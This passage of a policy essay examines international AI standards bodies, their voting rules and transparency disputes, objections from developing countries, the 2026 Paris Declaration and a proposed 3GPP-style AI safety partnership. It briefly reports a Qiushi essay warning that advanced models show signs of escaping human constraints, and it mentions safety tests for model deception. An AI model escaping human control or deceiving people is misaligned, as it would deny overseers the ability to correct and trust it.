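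Formal votes come after experts have written the text. SC 42 has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend its main meetings, half of them online. Companies cannot vote, but their staff can join through national bodies, and a multinational can have employees in several delegations. Organisations such as Consumers International, the OECD and MLCommons can contribute without voting.

| Body | Who has the vote | How it decides |
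|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | One vote each, with the two conditions above |
| ITU | Governments; companies can join and draft | Normally by consensus |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies in Europe | At least 55 per cent of votes, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the voting countries' population |
| ETSI in the 1990s | Mainly companies | At least 71 per cent of votes, weighted by European turnover |

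Governments have more direct control in the ITU than in ISO or IEC, which is one reason American companies tend to prefer the other two. Those who support the ITU's work do not necessarily support binding global rules. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that participants in a 2025 discussion of interoperability and national sovereignty favoured voluntary frameworks and "primarily technical standards" that respect national law.

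### Votes by turnover

ETSI's system openly gave more votes to companies with more business in Europe, and a standard needed 71 per cent of the weighted vote to pass. If five companies each had 15 per cent and a hundred small ones shared the other 25 per cent, the five could pass a standard over the objections of the hundred. Any two of the five could also block one, since the rest would have only 70 per cent.

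Gandal and colleagues argue that this voting rule favoured European manufacturers and let a small minority push through "virtually any standard". They contrast it with the rules of American standards bodies, where foreign companies could take part equally even if they had no American revenue. Their claim about a small minority is overstated. In December 1997 W-CDMA won about 58 per cent of the weighted vote, well short of what it needed, and its supporters had to make a deal with the companies behind a rival design. The rule protected large European companies from outsiders such as Qualcomm, but it also forced them to bargain with one another.

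CEN and CENELEC weight votes by population, so a company cannot gain votes by selling more, though it can gain influence by paying staff to attend meetings for years. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the technology industry dominates JTC 21, Europe's AI standards committee. According to Euronews (2025), 54 of the committee's 143 members came from companies, 24 from consultancies and only 9 per cent from civil society.

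The European Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. By the other count, companies and consultancies together make up 55 per cent of the 143 members, but companies alone make up only 38 per cent. The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If some consultants described themselves as independent, industry would lose its majority even with the same members. It would then matter who those consultants' clients were, which the committee does not publish.

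Industry's presence is partly unavoidable, since companies employ many of the experts and will have to use the standards. The Commission also points out that a small-business association leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The Commission pays an average of 1.37 million euros a year to the consumer group ANEC and 366,000 euros to the European Trade Union Confederation. This money helps, but it has to cover their work on standards of all kinds, not only AI.

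### The Ombudsman asks for openness

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working papers, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended a meeting, or who those people worked for, when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission told the inquiry that even the committee's internal platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert.

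The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are different because they have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing those documents.

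Anjinho's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission monitors the standards bodies, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later she publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

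The Commission is not bound by suggestions, and it does not run CEN or CENELEC. But a technical committee can work openly. 3GPP posts companies' proposals and other meeting papers on a public server, so researchers can count which companies supported each proposal. If JTC 21 did the same, a regulator in Seoul could learn whether the committee's drafters rejected a particular test for technical or commercial reasons.

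### Objections from poorer countries

In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) reports that a delegate from Pakistan objected to a small group of countries and companies writing safety standards. South Africa asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few countries own most AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

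More seats on SC 42 would not satisfy all three. Developing countries already make up over a third of its members, and if enough of them voted together they might be able to block a standard. But to get their own concerns into the text, they need experts who can spend years on drafting. Costa Rica's complaint is about computing power and access to models, and no change to the voting rules would provide either.

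Orembo, who works for the policy institute Research ICT Africa, also questions what the standards are for. International safety testing concentrates on whether advanced models can do things like help with weapons or deceive people. She is more concerned with systems already in use, such as credit scoring that excludes informal workers or welfare software that offers no way to appeal. She cites a UN scientific panel's example of a system that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a mistake a model could make even if it passed every test for dangerous abilities.

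Her criticism is a fair argument for adding tests of local systems and giving someone the resources to run them. It doesn't count against tests for extreme risks, since a biological attack would also endanger countries without safety institutes. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, which would give African governments a body that could negotiate over standards using its own test results.

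### The diplomacy of late 2026

On 9 November 2026 governments and companies signed what the press called the Paris Call. The official text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some reports counted six governments and ten companies.

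The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Neither are South Korea and Singapore, which have been among the most active countries in joint testing. Of the ten members of the international measurement network, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed.

The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Developers should follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The words "or recognized" let a government accept a foreign standard, although nothing obliges it to.

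The text is much weaker on how any of this will happen. It sets no deadlines, whereas the GSM operators' memorandum, which was also short, set a date. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident reporting, the signatories merely recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections. The EU had so far failed to persuade President Trump. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the pact with Congress, but said it would take time. Her colleague Henna Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

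Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney chaired before he became Canada's prime minister. That board is not based on a treaty and cannot force governments to follow its recommendations. It relies on finance ministries, central banks and regulators to carry out what they have agreed, and a similar body for AI would need national regulators with comparable powers.

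On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments might agree on principles and an institution in that time, but they are unlikely to agree on test methods, given how long EN 18286 took.

The United States has opposed central control of AI by international bodies, as a White House adviser told the UN in September 2025. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 also called for countering Chinese influence in standards organisations. But American officials and companies still take part in technical work, including SC 42 and the measurement network. Washington seems to object much less to shared measurements than to a body that could tell American companies what to do.

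China has shown more interest in new international institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Both governments may therefore fear losing control of AI, but each distrusts institutions in which the other has a large role.

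### A 3GPP for AI safety

A partnership like 3GPP, whose regional members each publish the same text under their own name, could suit states that distrust one another because it needs no global regulator or treaty. CEN and CENELEC could represent Europe, TC260 China and ANSI the United States, alongside bodies from Japan, Korea, India and elsewhere.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an article by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, proposes that countries recognise one another's core AI safety standards. Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely. Under his proposal, developers would keep "governance passports", records of how they trained and tested their models, which officials in any country could check. A common standards body would be well placed to define what these records contain.

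The best evidence in favour is that 3GPP has survived serious conflict between its members' governments. In May 2019 the United States restricted exports of American technology to Huawei, one of the largest contributors to 5G. This left American engineers unsure what they could lawfully discuss in meetings that Huawei attended. A year later, although the government was still trying to keep Huawei out of American networks, the Commerce Department issued a rule letting American companies share technology for the purpose of writing standards, so that they could keep taking part in that work.

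That episode also shows the main weakness of the comparison. American companies needed a say in the 5G standard because the chips and phones they would sell had to follow it everywhere. A developer or government that left an AI safety partnership would not lose a comparable market.

Secrecy is another obstacle to shared standards. Engineers could discuss radio links openly because the details did not help anyone build a weapon. A thorough test of whether an AI model can assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons might itself help an attacker, and it could also reveal what a country's own models can do. The United States and China would be unlikely to share such tests, even if both agreed that the risks were serious.

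The European Commission could reject a partnership's text, as it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, so the text would probably need a European annex covering the AI Act's additional requirements. Other regions could add their own annexes, as long as none weakened the common part.

None of 3GPP's seven partners is from Africa or Latin America, so an AI safety body copied directly from it would draw the same complaint as in Geneva. Regional bodies from both continents would need seats from the start and money to send experts. Companies would also need to have less power than they do in 3GPP, because AI developers benefit from writing easy safety tests, whereas phone makers have to use the radio specifications they write, even bad ones.

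The case against a partnership is strong enough to rule out one that sets limits on acceptable risk, at least for now. A narrower partnership looks feasible. It could define terms, the format of incident reports, how to identify a model's version, and how to sample and grade answers. Countries can use these without agreeing on political speech or revealing how they test for weapons. SC 42 could do some of this work. Unlike 3GPP's partners, however, its members have not promised to adopt the results or to stop writing competing standards.

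Regulators would have to supply the pressure that customers supplied in telephony. Before drafting began, several of them could promise to accept test reports in the common format from a fixed date, as the GSM operators promised to buy equipment that did not yet exist. The nine governments that signed in Paris could start, preferably with Korea, Singapore and the EU. They would have to publish their drafts and leave seats open for the United States and China, because either country could easily refuse a standard it first saw in finished form.
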